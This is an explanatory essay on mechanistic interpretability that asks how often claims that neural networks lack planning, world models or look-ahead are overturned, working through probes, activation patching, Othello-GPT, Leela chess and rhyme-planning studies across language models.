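# How often are claims that neural networks lack a mechanism overturned? Selection effects and base rates

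## What is a negative claim about a network's internals, and what would overturn it?

A negative claim is a claim that a neural network, or a class of networks, lacks a given capacity, representation or mechanism. People have claimed, for example, that language models do not plan ahead, that they have no model of the world behind the words, and that they cannot reason. A presence claim is a claim that a network does have such a feature. Researchers have overturned some negative claims in memorable ways, and people now cite those reversals as a reason to distrust new ones. Whether the record supports that distrust depends on how often negative claims turn out to be false, and counting those cases requires some agreement on what a claim covers and what evidence would decide it.

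### How researchers look inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its parameters are the strengths of its connections. They start at random values, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to make the network slightly better at predicting, in a language model's case, the next word. Its activations, or internal activity, are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every word or word fragment has its own list of activations, and each layer adds its results to that list. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) says that they do not amount to an explanation. Nobody wrote the procedures that the network follows, so researchers have to investigate whether it plans.

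A probe is a small model that reads one piece of information from a network's internal activity. To test whether a network registers that the subject of a sentence is plural, researchers run it on many sentences for which they know the answer, record the activations $h$ at some layer, and train a simple classifier, usually of the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, to predict the answer from $h$. If the classifier predicts well on new sentences, the information can be read from the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers, but a probe is itself trained, and a flexible one can fit meaningless patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the usual check, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its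 accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

A network may not use information that a probe can read from it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations in the middle of a run and watch the output. If the probe found the information along a direction $w$, they can replace the activation vector $h$ with $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$, which removes only the part of $h$ along $w$. In another method, activation patching, they record activations on one input, paste them into a run on a second input, and measure how far the output shifts towards the output for the first. A shift is good evidence that the network uses the information, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Quanta Magazine also describes "emergent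 self-repair", in which other components take over the job of a part that researchers have switched off.

Probes and targeted interventions need someone to guess what to look for. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead. Single neurons make poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks pack in more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a mix of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Its training minimizes

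$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each entry is active and $D$ turns that list back into an activation. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most entries to zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most. A transcoder is a close relative that imitates what one block of the network computes, from input to output.

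A circuit is a map of how a network's components or features feed one another to produce an output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, mapped circuits in the Qwen-3 language models on prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if "accountant" is to follow. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared, and they fed other features that promote "an". Setting planning features like those for "accountant" to zero made the right article less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts where a model had failed made it more likely. Both effects appeared almost only where the right article was "an", the rarer form, which a model has to produce against its tendency toward "a".

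### The parts of a claim

No one can test the claim that "language models don't plan" without knowing which system the evidence comes from, what capacity is supposedly missing, how broadly the claim applies, what it is based on, and when its author made it.

The system is a particular version of a trained network. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint (a copy saved during training) may not hold at another. In some small experiments, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt appeared during training and later gave way to memorization, while the network's overall performance was still improving. The scope is whether the claim covers one trained model, a family of models, or every network of some kind. The date matters because "language models" refers to different systems in 2026 than it did in 2020.

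The basis is what the claim rests on, and there are four common ones:

- A general argument, such as "a system trained only to predict the next word has no reason to look further ahead".
- Observed behavior. The essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, first posted in 2024, collected evidence of this sort, including language models' failures at rearranging colored blocks and at scheduling meetings.
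- A failed internal search, as when a probe cannot read the information.
- A theorem. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2025 that researchers had shown hard mathematical bounds on what transformers can do with problems whose solution has to be assembled from the solutions to subproblems.

A negative claim based on a theorem usually fails because the theorem is applied to networks that don't meet its assumptions. Behavior is unreliable evidence about internals because a network can have a mechanism that is too weak to determine its output. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models, although these models often chose the wrong article and anyone judging by their answers would have concluded that they had no such features.

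### What the claim denies

Someone who says that a network has no plan or world model may mean that the network does not encode the relevant information, does not use it, or does not organize it as a plan or world model.

Encoding is the least demanding of these. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that the signal leaving the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, though a simple decoder could extract it only after further processing. A claim that a network does not encode something therefore usually means that the network does not encode it in an accessible form.

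A network may encode information that it does not use. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that structures that seem important in a language model may be left over from training and no longer do anything. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models finish rhyming couplets and examined the activations at the line break, before the second line begins. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from those activations. They then replaced the activations with ones from the line break of a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the ending to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time (with only five pairs of prompts, the plausible range is 48% to 78%). It did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. The claim that a model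 does not encode the rhyme at the line break is therefore false for all three models, but the claim that it does not use the rhyme there is false only for Gemma and looks true for the other two.

A claim about organization needs still more evidence. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future outputs perfectly, but that would not be planning. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and also causes it to produce a lead-up that fits the word (backward planning). The "accountant" features meet the second condition because they cause the model to output "an". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for mechanisms in general in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that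 showing a component matters does not show what it does or how its role fits with those of other components.

A plan in this sense requires use, and use requires encoding. Denying encoding is therefore the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, since a sound probe result is enough. Denying that there is a plan is the weakest claim, and a probe result does not refute it. The word "representation" can refer to encoding alone or to encoding and use together. Baker and colleagues note that in machine learning almost any internal state that depends on the input counts as a representation of it. Harding's 2023 criteria, as described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require that the system use the information for its task. So the claim "the network has no representation of X" can be false in the first sense and true in the second.

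### Four verdicts

In light of later evidence, a negative claim can have one of four statuses. It is *overturned* if the network it describes turns out to have the mechanism. It is *confirmed* if a search that could have found the mechanism did not, or if researchers showed that a different mechanism produces the behavior. It is *superseded* if a later or differently trained network has the mechanism but the claim still holds for the original network. It is *untested* if nobody has run a search that could have overturned it. A claim about many networks can be confirmed for those that researchers have searched and untested for the rest.

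What would overturn a negative claim depends on the claim's scope. Suppose that in March 2024 someone writes that an invented language model, Alder-1, keeps no running score when it reads tennis commentary and estimates the state of play from the last few words. Two years later, a larger model, Alder-2, is released. The original claim could have had any of three scopes.

| What researchers find | "Alder-1 keeps no score" | "Alder models keep no score" | "No network trained to predict text keeps a score" |
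|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks inside any model | untested | untested | untested |
| Alder-1 keeps a score and uses it | overturned | overturned | overturned |
| An able search of Alder-1 finds no score; nobody searches other models | confirmed | confirmed for Alder-1, untested for the rest | confirmed for Alder-1, untested for the rest |
| Alder-2 keeps a score and uses it; nobody has found one in Alder-1 | superseded | overturned | overturned |

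The last row causes most of the difficulty because the same discovery about Alder-2 counts as a reversal under two readings but not the third, and the author of the remark may never have considered which was meant. The date can also change the result in the middle column. If "Alder models" meant those that existed in March 2024, Alder-2 supersedes the claim but does not overturn it. Calling a claim superseded doesn't tell us whether anyone searched Alder-1, so the claim may also be confirmed, or it may never have been tested itself.

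### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

A negative claim means that in every network $n$ it covers, no internal structure $s$ performs the function in question. One pair $(n, s)$ where $s$ performs the function refutes the claim. Proving the claim by search would require ruling out every pair.

That is not feasible inside a network. Information may lie along any direction in the activations, in a curved arrangement that a simple probe cannot follow, or across several layers at once. A low probe score can mean that the information is missing or that the probe was too simple, so Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. They also point out that unchanged behavior after a deletion does not show that the network ignored what researchers deleted. Their survey lists verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks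 that require internal analysis, because behavioral tests can only confirm presence. Internal analysis does provide better evidence of absence, but by the survey's own account of its tools, that evidence is not conclusive.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same observation about software, that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that Dijkstra knew of exceptions. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, it can be tested on all of them. Exhaustive testing can also settle a narrow enough claim about a network's behavior, and a theorem can rule out a mechanism for a whole class of networks. Neither method is usually available for claims about what a large trained network contains.

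The remaining evidence falls short of proof. Its weight depends on the search's sensitivity, the probability that it would find the mechanism if the mechanism were there. An empty result is much stronger evidence if the method reliably finds the same mechanism in other networks than if nobody has tried it on a known case. Researchers can also support a negative claim by showing that something else produces the behavior. But according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behavior it is meant to explain, so a second mechanism could still be at work in the rest.

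The asymmetry also holds only if the refuting discovery is sound. The survey cites work showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialized network appear to follow a chosen algorithm. Anyone who accepted such a result as a refutation would reject a correct negative claim.

### The track-record argument

The plainest form of the argument is that claims that neural networks lack some capacity have often proved wrong, so the next such claim deserves little trust. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that people repeatedly say language models can never do something, only for the next version to do it, and concludes that "By default we should probably be skeptical of such claims." It still took the evidence for such limits seriously, but a review by the same author 18 months later reported that essentially all of the most compelling evidence had stopped holding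 for the leading models within four months. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan describes one such claim as the latest in 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks, and lists six earlier examples from memory.

The argument is strong against a claim of "never", since a single later model is enough to overturn it. It is weaker against a claim about one existing model. According to the 2024 author's review, a capability the skeptics call missing is usually present in the next generation. That supersedes a claim about the current generation without showing it was wrong, because the older model may have lacked the capability all along.

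The other doubt is whether the examples are representative. Chan's came "off the top of my head", and the 2024 essay describes a familiar pattern without counting cases. A confident "never" that fails within a year makes a good story, but people have little reason to mention a claim again if nobody refutes or checks it. Reversals may therefore come to mind easily because they are memorable, whether or not they are common.

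## Which famous reversals make these claims look unreliable?

Lawrence Chan wrote his list in June 2025, after researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of leading language models collapsed on puzzles above a certain size. They took this as a sign of a fundamental barrier to general reasoning. Chan pointed out that each of the six earlier claims on his list has a standard reply. The table lists the claims and replies, and adds how each reply affects the original claim.

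| Claim | Basis | Standard reply | The original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer networks cannot compute "one or the other but not both" (Minsky and Papert, 1960s) | theorem | Modern networks have many layers | still true, superseded |
| Undifferentiated, fully connected networks cannot learn important aspects of language (Gary Marcus, 1990s and 2000s) | general argument | Language models have a different design | superseded |
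| Networks are so flexible that learning is hard in the worst case (statistical learning theorists, 1990s to mid-2010s) | theorem | Very flexible networks generalize well on real data | still true, but a poor guide to practice |
| Language models are "stochastic parrots" that link words without regard to meaning | general argument | Larger models have fewer of the problems that the early papers described | mostly superseded |
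| Transformers cannot learn causality from statistical data | general argument | Language models answer causal questions in ways that memorization cannot explain | overturned, if that evidence is sound |
| Language models fail at puzzles that people find simple | observed behavior | Scale and research effort have fixed many such failures | superseded |

The list is persuasive because in every story someone announces a limit and networks get past it. But most of the replies don't refute the original claim. Chan answers Marcus by saying that current models are not undifferentiated, fully connected networks, and so concedes Marcus's point about earlier networks that were.

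The entry on flexibility is similar. Theorists measured flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. If it is high, a model may need a lot of data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes the experiment that changed many minds, in which Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on random labels. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. One large network learned 95.2% of the random labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection. So the networks were flexible enough to memorize anything, as the theorists had feared, but they still generalized when trained on true labels.

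A list made from memory favors claims that already have a well-known reply, and Chan said he was no expert in the literature. His post also names three limits that he takes more seriously (trouble with very long inputs, sensitivity to wording, and unreliability), none of which is on the list. The entries aren't fully independent either, since Marcus appears in two of them. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* also uses his writing as its example of the pattern. Chan did not rest his case on the list, however. He reran some of the Apple experiments and found mundane explanations for two of the collapses: models declined to write out thousands of moves one by one, and the larger versions of one puzzle had no solution.

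None of the claims on the list were based on a search inside a trained network. The best-known reversal of a claim that was based on such a search involves a small model that learned to play Othello.

### Othello: a measured absence that fell

By 2022 some researchers had argued that training on sequences is inherently limiting, because a network could do well by memorizing "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of what produced the sequences. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) traces the philosophical version of this argument to Bender and Koller (2020) and a mathematical one to Merrill and colleagues (2021). The argument applied to any network trained only to predict what comes next, but the version that Li and colleagues describe was hedged, holding only that good performance *might* come from surface statistics.

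The researchers tested the idea on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. They wrote each game as a list of squares and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games could not explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, a model trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

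They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. The best error rate for a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network was 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could detect. A nonlinear probe, with one extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network but only to about 25% on the untrained one.

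Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by adjusting its activations until the nonlinear probe read a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 before the intervention to 0.12 after it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Othello-GPT therefore encodes the board and uses it to choose moves, which is enough to overturn the claim that *no* sequence predictor builds a model of the process that produces its data.

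Because the linear probes did so badly in the same experiments, Li and colleagues also made a negative claim, that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The claim covered only Othello-GPT, in two versions with different training data, and was based on a failed search of the model's internals that included a sensible control.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned that conclusion within a year. Wattenberg had also worked on the original study. The three used the published weights of the version trained on random games and the same kind of linear probe, but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that the nonlinear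 probe had reached on black and white.

A little algebra explains why the labels mattered so much. For an occupied square, let $s = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $s = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p = 1$ if black is about to move and $p = -1$ if white is. The disc is black exactly when $sp = 1$. Suppose that the network encodes $s$ and $p$ separately and a linear probe tries to recover the color with a score $as + bp + k$ that should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require

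$$a + b + k > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + k > 0,$$

which add up to $k > 0$. The two white cases require

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + k < 0,$$

which add up to $k < 0$. No linear probe can satisfy both. This is the same function that defeated single-layer networks in the 1960s, and one extra layer is enough to compute it, which is why the nonlinear probe succeeded. The 75% also makes sense: about half of the squares are empty on average, and a probe that recognized those and guessed the other colors would score roughly that.

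The interventions confirmed that the model uses the simpler code. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 for the more elaborate nonlinear method and 2.72 with no intervention. They also erased a disc by adding the "empty" vector, with 0.02 errors. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as expected if the network tracks ownership.

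A linear probe for black and white still does badly, so the original measurement stands. The conclusion drawn from it was wrong, because the network did encode the board linearly, under labels that nobody had tried. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. A nonlinear probe had already found the board in 2022, so the mistake was about the form of the representation, which is less serious than declaring that there was none.

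The presence claim also has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT increasingly often computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read. They suspect that it also has simpler rules for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Interventions on the board still worked in late games, with 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use more than one mechanism at once. Someone who studied only the endgame shortcuts could have mistaken them for the model's only mechanism.

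Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that matches internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were similar across models. This makes it unlikely that the 2022 result was an accident of one small network. But the models were all trained on Othello, so the results are weaker evidence about how well a model trained on ordinary text represents the ordinary world.

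### Chess: looking ahead without a search program

Strong chess programs traditionally search by playing out possible continuations, evaluating the resulting positions and choosing the move that leads to the best one. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines search with a neural network that suggests promising moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network receives one position, processes it once through 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

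A chess network like Leela could be relying on a huge collection of rules of thumb about the current position. Jenner and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they do not name anyone who had claimed it about Leela. Jenner expected the opposite. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, he recalls feeling "pretty convinced" that a network this strong had to do something like search. The clearest statement of the negative claim comes from a commenter under the post, who had been under the impression that transformers do not learn search in chess. The paper therefore reversed a loose expectation that only some people held.

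The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500 positions where rules of thumb are least likely to be enough. Each puzzle's line of play consists of Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's follow-up.

If Leela looks ahead, it must store information about the follow-up somewhere, and the researchers guessed that it would be on the square where the follow-up lands. They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. Then they patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time. Patching the follow-up's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability) by 1.88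 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the landing square of Leela's first move, patching the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the follow-up's landing square back to that of the first move. Blocking that connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped those heads from passing on the consequences of the follow-up, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

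Finally, they built a probe that imitates the layer-12 head. It estimates the probability that the follow-up lands on square $y$ from the activations $h_y$ on that square and the activations $h_{t_1}$ on the landing square $t_1$ of the first move:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned, and the softmax turns the scores for all squares into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time on Leela and 15% on an untrained copy.

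These results are good evidence that Leela both encodes its follow-up and uses it, at least in hard tactical puzzles. As Jenner and colleagues note, the results do not show that Leela searches, which would mean comparing several lines of play. The commenter raised the more difficult objection that a network could learn patterns spanning several moves, for example that a certain knight move is strong when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the open file. Such a network would also encode the follow-up, but without a general procedure for computing what happens next. I would give the experiment with the piece-movement heads more weight here than the probe, since it suggests that Leela computes what a piece will do once it arrives. But a sufficiently rich set of patterns could probably produce that effect too.

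Later studies have mostly strengthened the case. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Corrupting the squares that matter for one line often made Leela switch to the other, as one would expect if the network considers both. The effects varied a lot with the type of position and nearly vanished in some types.

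Cruz also reports a failed search. Patching found no significant direct role for the opponent's replies in any type of puzzle where they land on a square of their own, although probes could read the replies from the activations. Jenner and colleagues had seen a similar gap and suggested that if an intervention makes the network overlook the opponent's best reply, its own first move looks no worse than before, so the log odds need not fall. Patching would then have little sensitivity to this mechanism, however important it was. Whether Leela uses the replies is still unsettled.

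In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Jenner and colleagues had excluded these because they saw no reason to expect the network to represent the best line when its answer was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. These positions showed signs of look-ahead similar to those in solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Later layers had shifted the choice toward safer play, and when the researchers pushed the activations the other way, Leela recovered the right move in 71.7% of cases. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. As with the planning features in the smaller Qwen-3 models,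 the chosen moves alone did not reveal what the network had computed.

The most recent follow-up, *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), extends the finding to a very different kind of network, an image generator that draws its next move on a picture of the board. It was trained to produce only that move, yet probes predicted the opponent's reply and the move after that better than any baseline, including one given the board and the correct first move. The probes worked best halfway through the network. They show that the network encodes these later moves, but not that it uses them.

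### General arguments and failed searches

The Othello and chess cases allow a rough check of whether claims based on argument alone are overturned while those based on careful searches hold up.

| Negative claim | Who held it | Scope | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence predictors learn only surface statistics | the position that Li and colleagues set out to test | every network trained only on sequences | general argument | overturned as a universal claim |
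| Othello-GPT has no linear code for the board | Li and colleagues | two trained networks | failed internal search | overturned for the network trained on random games |
| Chess networks do not look ahead without a search program | a commenter, as an impression | chess transformers | general expectation | overturned for hard puzzles in Leela |
| Leela does not represent the winning line in puzzles it gets wrong | Jenner and colleagues, as a working assumption | one network | observed behavior | overturned for thousands of puzzles |
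| The opponent's reply has no direct role in Leela's choice | Cruz, with caveats | one network | failed internal search | open: the reply is encoded, its use is unclear |

Adding Chan's entries gives eleven claims. Nine rest on general arguments, loose expectations, theorems or observed behavior, and only two rest on a failed search inside the network. The other often-cited reversals fit the same pattern. Researchers have found rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and recovered maps of space and time from text-trained models, and both findings went against general arguments about what next-word prediction can teach. The hypothesis is therefore mostly right about the famous cases.

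The linear code in Othello-GPT is the clear exception. Li and colleagues compared their probe with an untrained network, tested every layer and used two sets of training data, but none of these precautions could have revealed that they were using the wrong labels. It would have helped to show that the probe could find this kind of board code in a network known to have one, but nobody had such a network.

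Jenner's post suggests that the chess project could easily have ended in a similar mistake. The team first planned to probe for future board positions, but choosing the labels was a bigger obstacle than Jenner had expected. Early results on ordinary tactical puzzles were noisy, often with small effects, and became clear only after the team removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve. If the team had stopped before that step, it might have published a careful report wrongly concluding that the network does little or no look-ahead.

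In both failed searches, though, another method had already found the information in the same network. The nonlinear probe could read the Othello board, and Cruz's probes could read the opponent's replies. The full set of results therefore suggested that each search might have failed because of its method. None of these cases involves a mechanism found after several different methods had missed it, which would be much stronger evidence against trusting failed searches.

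The count also can't show which kind of claim fails more often. Anyone can make a general argument about neural networks, and thousands of people have. Far fewer claims rest on a careful internal search, which takes months and requires access to the network's weights. If a thousand general arguments produced nine famous failures and ten careful searches produced one, the searches would have the higher rate of famous failures, at 10% compared with 0.9%.

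## Does the reversal on planning hold for other models?

The best-documented of the famous reversals concerns planning in language models, because several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in other models. It contradicted the belief that a network trained to predict the next word does not prepare for the words after it. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* called this the conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters". The qualification is fair, since one of the researchers behind the reversal wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that many in the field already thought good next-word prediction required much more. The researcher gave the example of a model that answers a question about who studies the stars with "An astronomer", where the choice of article depends on the noun that follows.

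The belief also overlooks how training works. A transformer working on the twentieth word reads activations that it computed at the nineteen before it, so what it computes early can reduce its errors later. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. Training adjusts the computation at position $i$ according to

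$$\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

The term with $j = i$ improves the prediction of the next word, and all the others improve later predictions. Next-word training therefore puts some pressure on models to prepare for later words. How much they respond to that pressure is an empirical question.

### Little preparation in small models

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why early activations might be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what it needs for the next word, and the result happens to be useful later too. Only pre-caching resembles planning. To measure it, they trained some models "myopically", keeping only the $j = i$ term of the sum above.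 A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs but has no training pressure to pre-cache, so if ordinary training gives a much lower error, pre-caching must be substantially improving the predictions.

They first built a task that practically requires it. At each step the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n .$$

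Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at step $n$ never helps with the answer at step $n$. But a small network that waits until the switch comes on has to compute ten sines at once, which is much harder than adding ten stored values. The ordinary two-layer models reached errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic ones stayed between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26. Probes also found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the ordinary models' activations at step $n$. These results already refuted the general argument that a network trained on one output at a time cannot learn to prepare for later ones.

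On ordinary text, however, myopic training reduced performance only slightly for models the size of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), and Wu and colleagues concluded that language models on this scale do not prepare for the future to a significant extent. The reduction grew with model size and was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

That is a careful, limited negative claim, and it leaves room for some planning even in GPT-2. A small gap shows that a model *could* predict about as well without pre-caching, but as Wu and colleagues note, it is little evidence of what any specific model does. The gap is also an average over all kinds of text, so it would barely change if a model planned only when writing couplets.

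### Claude's rhymes

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). They guessed that Claude wrote word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end of the line, so they expected a circuit with two parallel paths, one for meaning and one for sound, that joined at the last word.

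The statement is a recollection written after the result was known, but it is specific about what the team expected to see. It is also consistent with the LessWrong comment, since someone can believe that language models must look ahead a little and still doubt that this one plans a whole line of verse. The team's doubt makes the finding somewhat more credible, because people who expect a mechanism to be absent are less likely to read one into ambiguous evidence.

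The team used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can feed any later layer. At the line break, before Claude had written a word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". The same intervention had no effect at any other position in the prompt. The words leading up to the last one also changed, so the features influenced more than the ending.

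In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made Claude end the line with it 70% of the time. But the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or Claude may not always plan. As Jacopin pointed out in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they also did not report how strong their injections were, and nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the experiment from start to finish because the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

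There is still good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes, since the interventions changed its text in the way we would expect if it were planning. Outside researchers have checked whether other models do the same.

### Where other models keep the rhyme

After reading the first line of a couplet, a model could work out candidate rhymes at the line break, as Claude does. It could also wait until it needs a rhyme and then look back at the information at the last word of the first line. Researchers can test which of these a model does by intervening at the two positions.

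Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran the broadest comparison, on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They took ten groups of rhyming words and had an older Claude model write 105 first lines for each. To turn a line that rhymes with "wing" towards "light", they averaged the activations over many lines of each kind and added the vector

$$v = 1.5\,\left(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

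at a single position. At the last word of the first line, this worked in every model. In all but two of the weakest rhymers, the steered models hit the new rhyme roughly as often as they normally hit the correct one. At the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

Ma and Rui found much the same thing by patching activations in 14 models. Their comparison of three large models also showed that a rhyme can be readable at the line break without the model using it there. When they replaced the line-break activations at every layer at once with those from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of samples. None of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%, and the smaller Gemma-3 models almost never did. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops changing the rhyme at around layer 30, where patching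 the line break starts to change it. Five attention heads move the information from the last word to the line break, and patching that route alone changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

The two studies support each other. They used different interventions, and both singled out Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma 2 model, so their results don't conflict with the result on Gemma 2 9B. The success in Gemma 3 27B also makes the failures elsewhere more credible, because it shows that the method can find a line-break plan when there is one. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, partly because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts. Maar and colleagues also suspect that even in models that use the line break, some information travels directly from the last word to the second line, which would weaken the effect of any change made at the line break alone. A model that relied on both positions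 could therefore appear to rely on only one.

Another problem is that many of the smallest models hardly rhyme. In Qwen3-0.6B, even patching the last word changed the rhyme in only 1% of samples. We can learn very little from failing to find a rhyme plan in such a model, since it may have no rhyme to plan.

Jacopin searched small models most persistently, testing four with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. He split Anthropic's result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there. He reproduced the first, but the position that worked was the end of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, where almost any push towards a word has its greatest effect. He did not reproduce the other two.

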